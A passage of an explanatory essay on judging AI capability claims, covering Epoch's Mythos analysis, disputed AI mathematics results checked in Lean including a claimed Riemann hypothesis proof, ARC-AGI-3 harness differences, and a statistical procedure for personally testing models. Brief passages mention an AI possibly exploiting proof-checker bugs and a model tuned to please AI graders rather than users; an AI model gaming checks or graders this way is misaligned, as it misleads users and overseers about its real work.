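For the second skill, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch concluded that the jump was real and large.

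Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many tests, and that nothing terrible had followed GPT-5.5's release. They had read the test results correctly, but Epoch found two reasons why the scores were so close. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, and the early internal one was close to GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the one Glasswing's members received in April. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, meaning that both models scored close to the maximum and the tests could no longer separate them.

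The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, or about 3.6 times the baseline. A much better model could explain the increase, but Glasswing had also paid for much more searching. If each dollar of searching turned up as many flaws as before, spending 3.6 times as much would produce the May figure with no improvement in the model.

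Reports from individual users were mixed. Mozilla rated Mythos as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model went further than earlier tools.

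The curl result is hard to interpret because other AI scanners had already been through the code. Even a much better model would find almost nothing if those scanners had left little to find, but so would a model that was no better than them. Epoch took the result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thought the practical advantages of Mythos were more likely to be fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter, both of which save people time. Epoch did not think the model's abilities were just hype.

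How surprising the jump was depends on the baseline. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that Mythos did not break the trend after allowing for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that being able to make models larger again was itself a break. If so, Mythos is also evidence against Newport's account, in which making models larger had largely stopped improving them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours whom critics had accused of alarmism, was unusual in putting a number on his view, writing that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities. That was a reasonable position for someone who had not seen Epoch's index and was asking about both skills together.

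### Where past disappointment helped and where it misled

Distrust served people well when they applied it to a company's claims about its own product. They could reasonably doubt that GPT-5 would be an expert in every topic without having access to it. Distrust also led people to ask good questions about Mythos, such as how much humans had helped it and how much searching Glasswing had funded. The evidence on discovery was hard to interpret because the answers were uncertain.

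Past disappointments misled people when they used them to fill a gap in the evidence. In April 2026 most observers had no way to test Mythos, but they had the short, funny story of GPT-2 to draw on. In August 2025, after a disappointing product, some went from "OpenAI oversold this model" to "models have stopped improving", a claim that needs measurements over several releases, not just a judgment of one company's marketing. Those measurements existed, and Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* rejected the claim that progress had hit a wall at the time.

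People who had believed OpenAI's promises could also become too skeptical after GPT-5. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* describes being swept up in Altman's account of general intelligence being just around the corner, and says GPT-5 "shattered that trust". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) made the point that the more companies promise, the more an ordinary advance disappoints. Someone who had based their expectations on the measured trend would have lost less trust and had less reason to overcorrect.

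These cases can't prove that earlier disappointments caused the later doubts. Marcus has criticised neural networks on similar grounds since 1998 and would probably have doubted GPT-5 whatever its predecessors had been like. The people who brought up GPT-2 in 2026 may have made up their minds about Mythos first and then looked for an example. Anthropic's refusal to let the public use the model would have been a reason for suspicion even if GPT-2 had never existed.

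People remember these three releases, like the well-known forecasts by Amodei and Hinton, because they argued about them, so the releases don't show how often distrust of a new model turns out to be right.

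## Disputed claims in mathematics and how proof checking settled them

The arguments about GPT-5 and Mythos lasted for months because most people had only indirect evidence. Mathematicians can settle some arguments faster, because a computer can now check many proofs line by line. In October 2025, mathematicians mocked OpenAI for a false claim about GPT-5. Thirteen months later, they accepted a proof that a mathematician had found with Anthropic's Claude. It proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

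### Solutions that already existed

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems. People have solved some and forgotten others. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of them, so he began listing them in early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted on X that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that it had made progress on 11 others and that all of them had "been open for decades". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found published work that solved the problems. The Decoder adds that "open" on Bloom's site meant he personally didn't know of a solution.

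Weil's version was the least accurate of several. An earlier post had said that GPT-5 dealt with problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that ten more problems were "listed as open", which was true but easy to misread. Weil restated this as "previously unsolved", and later deleted his post. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

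Finding those papers was still useful. Bloom had tried to record which problems people had solved, and he had missed ten solutions. A solution can be hard to find if its author used different terms or was working on a more general question. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Terence Tao was among the mathematicians who pointed out the useful work AI had done.

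Others took the episode as evidence about AI's future. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The mistake was good evidence that OpenAI's executives did not check their claims carefully, but it showed almost nothing about whether a model could solve an open problem, since finding an existing answer doesn't show whether GPT-5 could have worked one out.

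### The Leiden Declaration

In June 2026 news outlets reported that mathematicians were warning governments about AI hype. Futurism called the warning perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet and took it to be about AI's ability to solve complex mathematical problems. The warning came from the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group of 16 people wrote. More than 150 experts had signed it by then, and the number later passed 2,600.

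In a two-sentence warning headed "Don't believe the hype", the working group tells policymakers that technology companies have a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. It advises policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases.

The group says that current AI tools can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and that companies misleadingly use particular mathematical tasks to measure how well their products reason in general. It does not deny that AI can solve hard problems, or name any kind of mathematics that AI cannot do. Most of the declaration is about other matters, such as who gets credit, what companies train their models on and who decides which questions mathematicians work on.

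A mathematician could therefore sign the declaration and still think very highly of AI's abilities, so the signatures are a poor guide to what mathematicians thought AI could do. Tao endorsed it, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. OpenAI had published a video featuring him a week before the declaration came out, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). He has also called on mathematicians to rethink their whole field because of AI, which suggests he doesn't think the technology is mostly hype. Peter Scholze, another leading mathematician who endorsed the declaration, said he works without AI and generally avoids text it has written, The Next Web reports.

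### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians write ordinary proofs for one another and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. Checking a long one can take months, and readers sometimes miss mistakes. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes formal proofs, which instead include every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice only a computer can check so many steps.

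Lean, the most popular program for this among mathematicians, works roughly as follows:

1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem as computer code, ideally with definitions from Mathlib, a shared library that experts have checked.
2. A person or an AI model writes the proof as code.
3. Lean's kernel, the part that does the checking, tests whether each step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

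The kernel's result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. Formal checking used to take too much work for most results. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. By September 2026, Anthropic's AI could produce a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with only a subscription to a frontier model.

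### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published results on roughly one in eleven. The 372 are evidence of the model's capability, but judging how reliably it solves open problems also requires knowing about the other 3,600 or so.

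The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but readers had barely started checking the rest. OpenAI had at least warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, a warning missing from Weil's post a year earlier.

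About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not. But Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, so Lean had not checked it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he gives the example of a manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper, though Buzzard thought that impressive too. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

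Hardly anyone doubted that much of the work was real. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called the release "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history", but noted that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, but she also recognised a completely new construction in it.

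Mathematicians who work on Lean reached a similar view. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) described reactions ranging from excitement to frustration, but thought it clear that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". They feared that enthusiasts rushing to put all of mathematics into formal code would do lasting damage if they did it badly.

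### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, put forward in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The number of primes up to *n* is close to what it would be if each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. The hypothesis implies that the difference between the two numbers never grows much faster than √*n*. When *n* is a trillion, √*n* is a million, while there are about 38 billion primes.

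On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. People had good reasons to be suspicious. As Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, someone claims a proof every year, and almost all of them are wrong. There was also no paper to read, only 17 million lines of Lean code, because a written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages. And Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" in his announcement and denied having a commercial motive, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026).

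The matter took about a day to settle. Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, and people who use Lean now worked through them:

| Buzzard's question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the problem? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
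| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) notes that the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof.

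Buzzard's last question was serious because bugs in Lean's kernel had in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, as Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Aaronson thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses. He still bet on the proof, partly because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate. According to Huxiu, Claude had written the kernel of one of the checkers, which would be a weak safeguard on its own. But Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that both Lean's own kernel and a separately written one found no errors.

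Alpöge's employer hardly mattered by then. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one listener gave his claim a 10% chance of being right and another, put off by the timing, gave it 0.1%. Suppose the checks pass every correct proof and one wrong proof in a million. Once the proof passes, Bayes' rule gives the first listener more than 99.99% confidence in the claim and the second 99.9%. If the checks passed one wrong proof in 100,000, the second listener's confidence would still be 99%. The developer's reputation made a much larger difference in the earlier example, where the independent test was far weaker.

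A second proof appeared on the same day as Alpöge's but fared differently. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

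The checks confirmed Alpöge's theorem but could not confirm his account of how he and Claude found it. He says he steered Claude to the right approach and that it "far outpaced" him near the end. Torres cites Quanta's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do when a specialist guides it for months, but it is weak evidence of what someone else would get from the same model in an afternoon.

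### What people still have to judge

Someone has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Buzzard gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as a statement but reject any attempt to prove it. A slip that made the theorem too easy to prove would be more dangerous. If someone required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

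Such slips are hard to spot when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. When Buzzard wrote, stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, required over 10,000 lines of new code. A correct formal proof can also differ from the written proof that comes with it, in which case Lean's check is evidence for the theorem but not for the written proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found such a difference in OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion.

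Lean couldn't have caught Weil's mistake either, which was to claim that nobody had solved the problems before. The solutions GPT-5 found may all have been correct, in which case formal versions of them would have passed. Bloom could correct Weil because he knew where GPT-5's answers came from. Lean also doesn't check who deserves credit for a result. In August 2026, experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its latest mathematical results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the usual standards for human mathematicians.

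Mathematicians must also decide how much a result matters. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI had already proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis by October, and that human experts had worked through that proof. Aaronson thought the weaker version already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. If he is right, the proof of the full hypothesis changed number theory less than its fame suggests. Mathematicians also want to understand why the hypothesis is true, which Aaronson expects to take years. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen steps that it leaves unproved.

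People can also dispute a result's importance to avoid changing their minds. In September, Aaronson (2026) complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* about people who dismiss whatever AI has just done and name something harder that would impress them. Someone can reasonably accept a proof and think it unimportant, but this is less reasonable if they had said beforehand that the result would change their view.

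Most work that people give to AI has no equivalent of Lean. A proof checker needs an exact statement of what counts as a correct answer and a way to test the whole answer against that statement. Programming comes close, but ordinary software tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Nobody can write down in advance exactly what would make a business plan or medical advice correct, so users have to judge the answer themselves or rely on the reputation of whoever supplied it.

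Automatic checking also helps companies train models, as Karpathy said of code and the Leiden working group says of mathematics. Mathematics is therefore likely to be both one of AI's best subjects and the one with the clearest evidence of what AI can do. The working group calls it an assumption that skill at proving theorems will extend to general reasoning, and neither the October manuscripts nor the Riemann proof tests that assumption.

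## Ways to test an impression of a model

Most people have no proof checker for their own work, so they often try to settle an argument about a model by quoting a benchmark score, which doesn't always help. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one test setup and 70.3% with another, according to figures from the nonprofit ARC Prize that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore each quote an accurate score that supports their view.

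### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups using the September version of the model. The standard harness is the same for every company and leaves the model to choose what to write down for later. The "provider adapter" also carries over the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

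OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the same two features, which ChatGPT and Codex also use. Without them, the model had to work out the game again on every move. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

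The choice of setup could change which company was ahead. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. The 38.3% figure would put OpenAI's model ahead, but it comes from a different set of games. The standard harness is the better guide for comparing models on equal terms, while the adapter is closer to what someone will get from ChatGPT or Codex.

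Comparing scores across the two setups gives a misleading trend. The results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September in the same column, which looks like a rise of 92 points in eight weeks. With the standard harness, the rise was 55 points. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited 99.9% as evidence that the model had saturated the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly points out the missing context, but its headline overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar help in July, so most of the difference between that and 99.9% probably came from the model.

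Neither score shows how well the model would do anyone's job. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result "great and impressive" but says the key question is how robust the ability is. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that the point of testing a system is to predict how it will perform in use. It distinguishes performance, the score on a particular test, from the underlying capability that produces it. A score of 80% could come from a strong system on hard questions or a weak one on trivial questions, and two systems that both score 99% may differ a lot in capability if the test is too easy to separate them.

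### Right once and right every time

Most published scores are also a poor guide to reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. They averaged 86% when a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they were capable of answering the questions but not fully reliable.

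A model that answers 97% of questions correctly can still make many visible mistakes. If mistakes are independent, someone who asks 20 questions has a 46% chance of seeing at least one. That person may post a screenshot of it, while a colleague using the same model sees nothing wrong.

Humanity's First Exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary simple questions, because the team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd. Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who works only with text would probably see fewer mistakes than someone who asks about photographs. Google's models were tested, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% for consistency, according to Faisal (2026), in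 *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

### Leaked questions and tests that models train for

A benchmark becomes less informative if its questions appear in the text that models learn from, because a model may then remember an answer it could not have worked out. Some organisations therefore keep questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports the best scores only on unpublished tasks, and Google has released only about a fifth of its exam.

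Another precaution is to reword the questions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with an 18-item questionnaire that the eight models it tested might have seen in training. The reworded version gave almost the same results (a correlation of 0.99), so the scores did not depend on the exact published wording. On a test of ability, a large drop in score after rewording would suggest that a model had memorised answers. A small drop would not rule this out, since the model could have learned the solution to a problem along with its wording.

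Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't stop a company from training a model on the same kind of question. The model may get better at those questions, but its score will then overstate its ability at anything else. Results may not carry over even within one benchmark. ARC Prize says a prize-winning entrant in its ARC-AGI-3 contest found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score.

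GPT-6.2 Astra may be a current example of both problems. Mowshowitz reports that it set a record on TasteVal, a benchmark meant to measure judgement about experiments, and that leaked questions might have contributed, though he doesn't show that they did. He says more about tuning, and thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He found that most user feedback was negative despite the high scores.

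If a benchmark uses AI to grade answers, a model that has learned to tailor its answers to such graders will score well without being more useful. But Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who chose to post them. High scores could also mean that the model is much stronger at hard scientific problems, which few users have.

### A test for one person

Published scores can narrow the choice to a few models, but finding out how well one of them does a particular person's work requires trying it on that work. Most people try a new model informally. Duke, in *It's just a model*, gave GPT-6 Astra a few problems he was working on and thought it handled them well, but could not really compare it with Claude Fable 5.1 because he "didn't do formal comparisons or anything like that". A more careful test takes seven steps:

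1. Record the date, the model version, the access tier, the effort setting, and any tools or instructions the model has.
2. Choose about 20 tasks from real work before seeing any results, and decide what will count as success.
3. Write down the probability that the model will succeed at each task.
4. Run each task in a new conversation, and repeat some of them.
5. When comparing two models, hide which one produced each answer before judging.
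6. To measure time saved, toss a coin to decide which new jobs to do with AI, and log how long every job takes.
7. Score the predictions and set a date for the next test.

A bookkeeper who wants to know whether a model can match a client's invoices to bank payments can test it on last month's files. The bookkeeper already knows the right answers, so checking is quick. Choosing every fifth file would be better than choosing memorable ones, which are likely to be unusually difficult or strange. The test should have roughly the same mix of easy and hard files as the work the bookkeeper would hand over.

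The first step matters because settings can change a result more than a new model does. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard harness. It scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level with the adapter. Wording matters too, at least for small models. *Measured or Real?* (2026) put 2,365 school science questions to models in 32 ways, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. One small model's accuracy varied by 26 percentage points, while two others varied by 8 and 4.

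Willison has a lighter test: he asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. He tried it on GPT-6 Astra at several effort levels and recorded what each drawing cost. The low-effort drawing cost 9.55 cents, and he thought it was better than any by GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model reliably put the pelican's legs on both sides of the frame only at maximum effort. Someone who tried just one level would have missed one of these findings. A pelican drawing is weak evidence about other work, and a company could train for such a well-known test, but Willison's record makes the test easy to repeat.

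### How many tries

Suppose the model matches all the invoices correctly in the first five files. The bookkeeper might conclude that it hardly ever fails, but a model that fails 45% of the time would still get five files right in a row about once in twenty such tests. After *n* successes and no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
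|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The true rate is probably lower than these worst-case limits, but twenty successes are too few to justify leaving a model unsupervised on work where an error rate of one in fifty would be serious.

The formula assumes independent tries at the same kind of work. Running a model twenty times on one file shows how reliably it handles that file, while running it once on each of twenty files is a better test of its bookkeeping in general. Running it four times on each of five files gives less information about its general performance than using twenty separate files, because a model that fails on a file once is likely to fail on it again. The repeated runs do show whether failures are consistent, which matters because people can learn to avoid a consistent failure more easily than a random one.

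Repeating a question also helps to separate a difference between models from ordinary variation. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* asked models for their positions repeatedly. On average, a model's answers differed from its own earlier ones 13% of the time and from other models' answers 22% of the time, so more than half of the disagreement a user would see from asking two models once could appear between two runs of the same model. Claude Opus 5's answers varied least, at 5%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's varied most, at 21%.

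### Comparing two models

The bookkeeper might also want to know whether a new model is better than the old one. Both should get the same files and instructions. Files on which both succeed or both fail can't show which is better, so only the others count. Suppose the models differ on six of the twenty files, and the new one wins all six. If they were equally good, each of these files would be like a coin toss, and the chance of one model winning all six would be

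2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 3%

The formula doubles the chance because the old model could have won all six instead. If the new model wins all six, that is fairly strong evidence in its favor. Five wins out of six is much weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 22% of the time. Trying many models makes a lucky result more likely. In ten independent comparisons between equally good models, each with six differing files, there is a 27% chance that at least one ends six to nil.

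For work without a single right answer, such as a letter to a client, the bookkeeper has to judge quality and should do so blind. A colleague or a short script can remove the names from the two models' letters, put them in the same format and randomise their order. This keeps the developer's reputation from influencing the judgement, although regular users may recognise a model's style.

Random order also matters when an AI model is the judge. In *Robots in the City* (2026), two models chose one image from each pair, then saw the same pairs again. They repeated their choice in 81% and 82% of trials when the images stayed in place, but only 74% and 75% when the images swapped sides. On the closest comparison, one model repeated its choice only 52% of the time after a swap, about the rate expected from guessing. Swapping the images made the judgements less stable, but they were fairly unstable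 even without a swap. An AI judge should see each pair several times in both orders, and a person should check some of its verdicts.

### Measuring time

To find out whether a model saves time, a bookkeeper can define each job and then toss a coin to decide whether to use the model for it, as in METR's trial of programmers. The bookkeeper has to follow the result and log the time each job takes, including time spent writing prompts, checking answers and fixing mistakes.

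Small tests of this kind can detect only large effects. Suppose the standard deviation of job times is half the average time, which is plausible when some clients are much messier than others. With ten jobs each way, the measured difference has a margin of error of about 44% of the average time. Forty jobs each way would reduce the margin to 22%, still too large to detect a 10% saving.

The bookkeeper can narrow the margin of error by forecasting each job's time before the coin toss, then using the forecasts to allow for some jobs being longer than others. The forecasts of METR's programmers had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times, and forecasts about that good would shrink the margin by a fifth. Adding jobs for several months also helps, provided the model stays the same. Finding no clear difference after twenty jobs is some evidence against AI making a person three times as fast,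 but it doesn't show that AI makes no difference.

### Scoring the predictions

The probabilities from the third step show how good the bookkeeper's impression of the model was. A standard way to score them is the Brier score, which averages the squared distance between each prediction and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *p* is the predicted probability of success, and *o* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 0. Suppose the model succeeds on seven files out of ten:

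| Predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 30% for every file | 0.37 |
| 50% for every file | 0.25 |
| 70% for every file | 0.21 |
| 90% for every file | 0.25 |
| 90% for five files that all succeed, 40% for five of which two succeed | 0.125 |

An enthusiast who always says 90% does no better than someone who has no idea and always says 50%, and a sceptic who always says 30% does worse than either. The predictions in the last row score much better than the others because they separate the files the model can handle from those it may not, so a person who can make them knows which files to delegate. Someone who always says 70% is well calibrated but has no reason to treat any file differently.

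Ten predictions are too few to judge anyone harshly. If the model's true success rate were 90%, it would still succeed on seven or fewer files out of ten about 7% of the time. Scores from several tests are more useful, particularly if someone always overestimates or always underestimates the model.

### When to test again

Results from a private test go out of date quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Later OpenAI models did far better with the standard harness:

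| 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

In spring, OpenAI's models could hardly play an unfamiliar game, but anyone who still believed this in September was wrong. Performance on most kinds of work will change more slowly, and mediocre results on invoices could stay mediocre for a year. The only way to know is to check, so it makes sense to repeat the test about every three months and whenever a new model replaces the old one.

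The next test should reuse the old tasks, so that the results are comparable, and add new ones in case the old ones have leaked into training data. Posting the tasks online makes a leak likely. Typing them into a chatbot may too, because some companies train on users' conversations unless the user opts out.

### Agreeing on a test with someone else

Two people who disagree about a model can use the same procedure, but they should first agree on what results would change their minds. Suppose an enthusiast expects the model to get 90% of the bookkeeper's files right and a sceptic expects 50%. If it gets 17 of 20 right, the sceptic should concede, because that result is about 175 times as likely on the enthusiast's estimate as on the sceptic's. If it gets 14 right, the result favours the sceptic by about four to one, but 70% is equally far from both estimates, and the best conclusion is probably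 that both were wrong. If both had expected 70%, their disagreement must be about something else, such as how harmful the errors are, and no test of accuracy would settle it.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan tried to find such tests for a much larger disagreement. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried that AI could become very capable inside AI companies and then affect everyone else with little warning. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected slower change because he thought AI would have to learn much of what it needs from real use, where mistakes have serious consequences.

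Cotra suggested several observations, and Narayanan said how much each would change his views. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even slowly and at great expense. It would be "a big shift" if, by 2025 or 2026, a general assistant could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want to use it. Records showing that AI companies were letting AI make decisions across broad areas of their work would also change his views substantially. Cotra said less about what would reassure her, but she agreed that they should watch how well skills learned in games and simulations carry over to messier tasks.

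Cotra and Narayanan's conditions are hard to apply because they didn't specify a list of errands, a success rate or a judge. For example, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra offers the model for tasks such as apartment hunting and getting an appointment at the motor vehicle office, and reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. One person could see this as the assistant Cotra described, while another could say that nobody wants an assistant that fails more than a quarter of the time. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is clearer because it specifies the tasks and the pass mark.

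Narayanan argued against making every condition so exact, because questions that anyone can mark right or wrong tend to be very narrow, and someone can lose on all of them without their broader view being false. He proposed collecting many indicators for each worldview and having people judge which worldview fits the results better. This keeps the test closer to what the two sides disagree about but leaves more room to argue over the result, so they should at least choose the indicators and judges in advance.

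In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more formal approach called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the questions that divide them. Its 22 participants disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The final median estimates were 20% among the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither side had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The institute expected one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point. That is a modest effect, but the participants were arguing about an event decades away. A disagreement about whether a model can match invoices should be easier to settle, because both sides can see the answer the same afternoon.

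### Whether testing improves judgement

Nobody seems to have tested whether this procedure as a whole gives people a more accurate view of AI. The part with the best evidence is finding out the right answers, which made students warier of a bad adviser and helped people predicting share prices judge their own ability in the experiments described earlier. Practice alone is not enough. People who used a chatbot for easy tasks without seeing their times became keener on it, even though it slowed them down.

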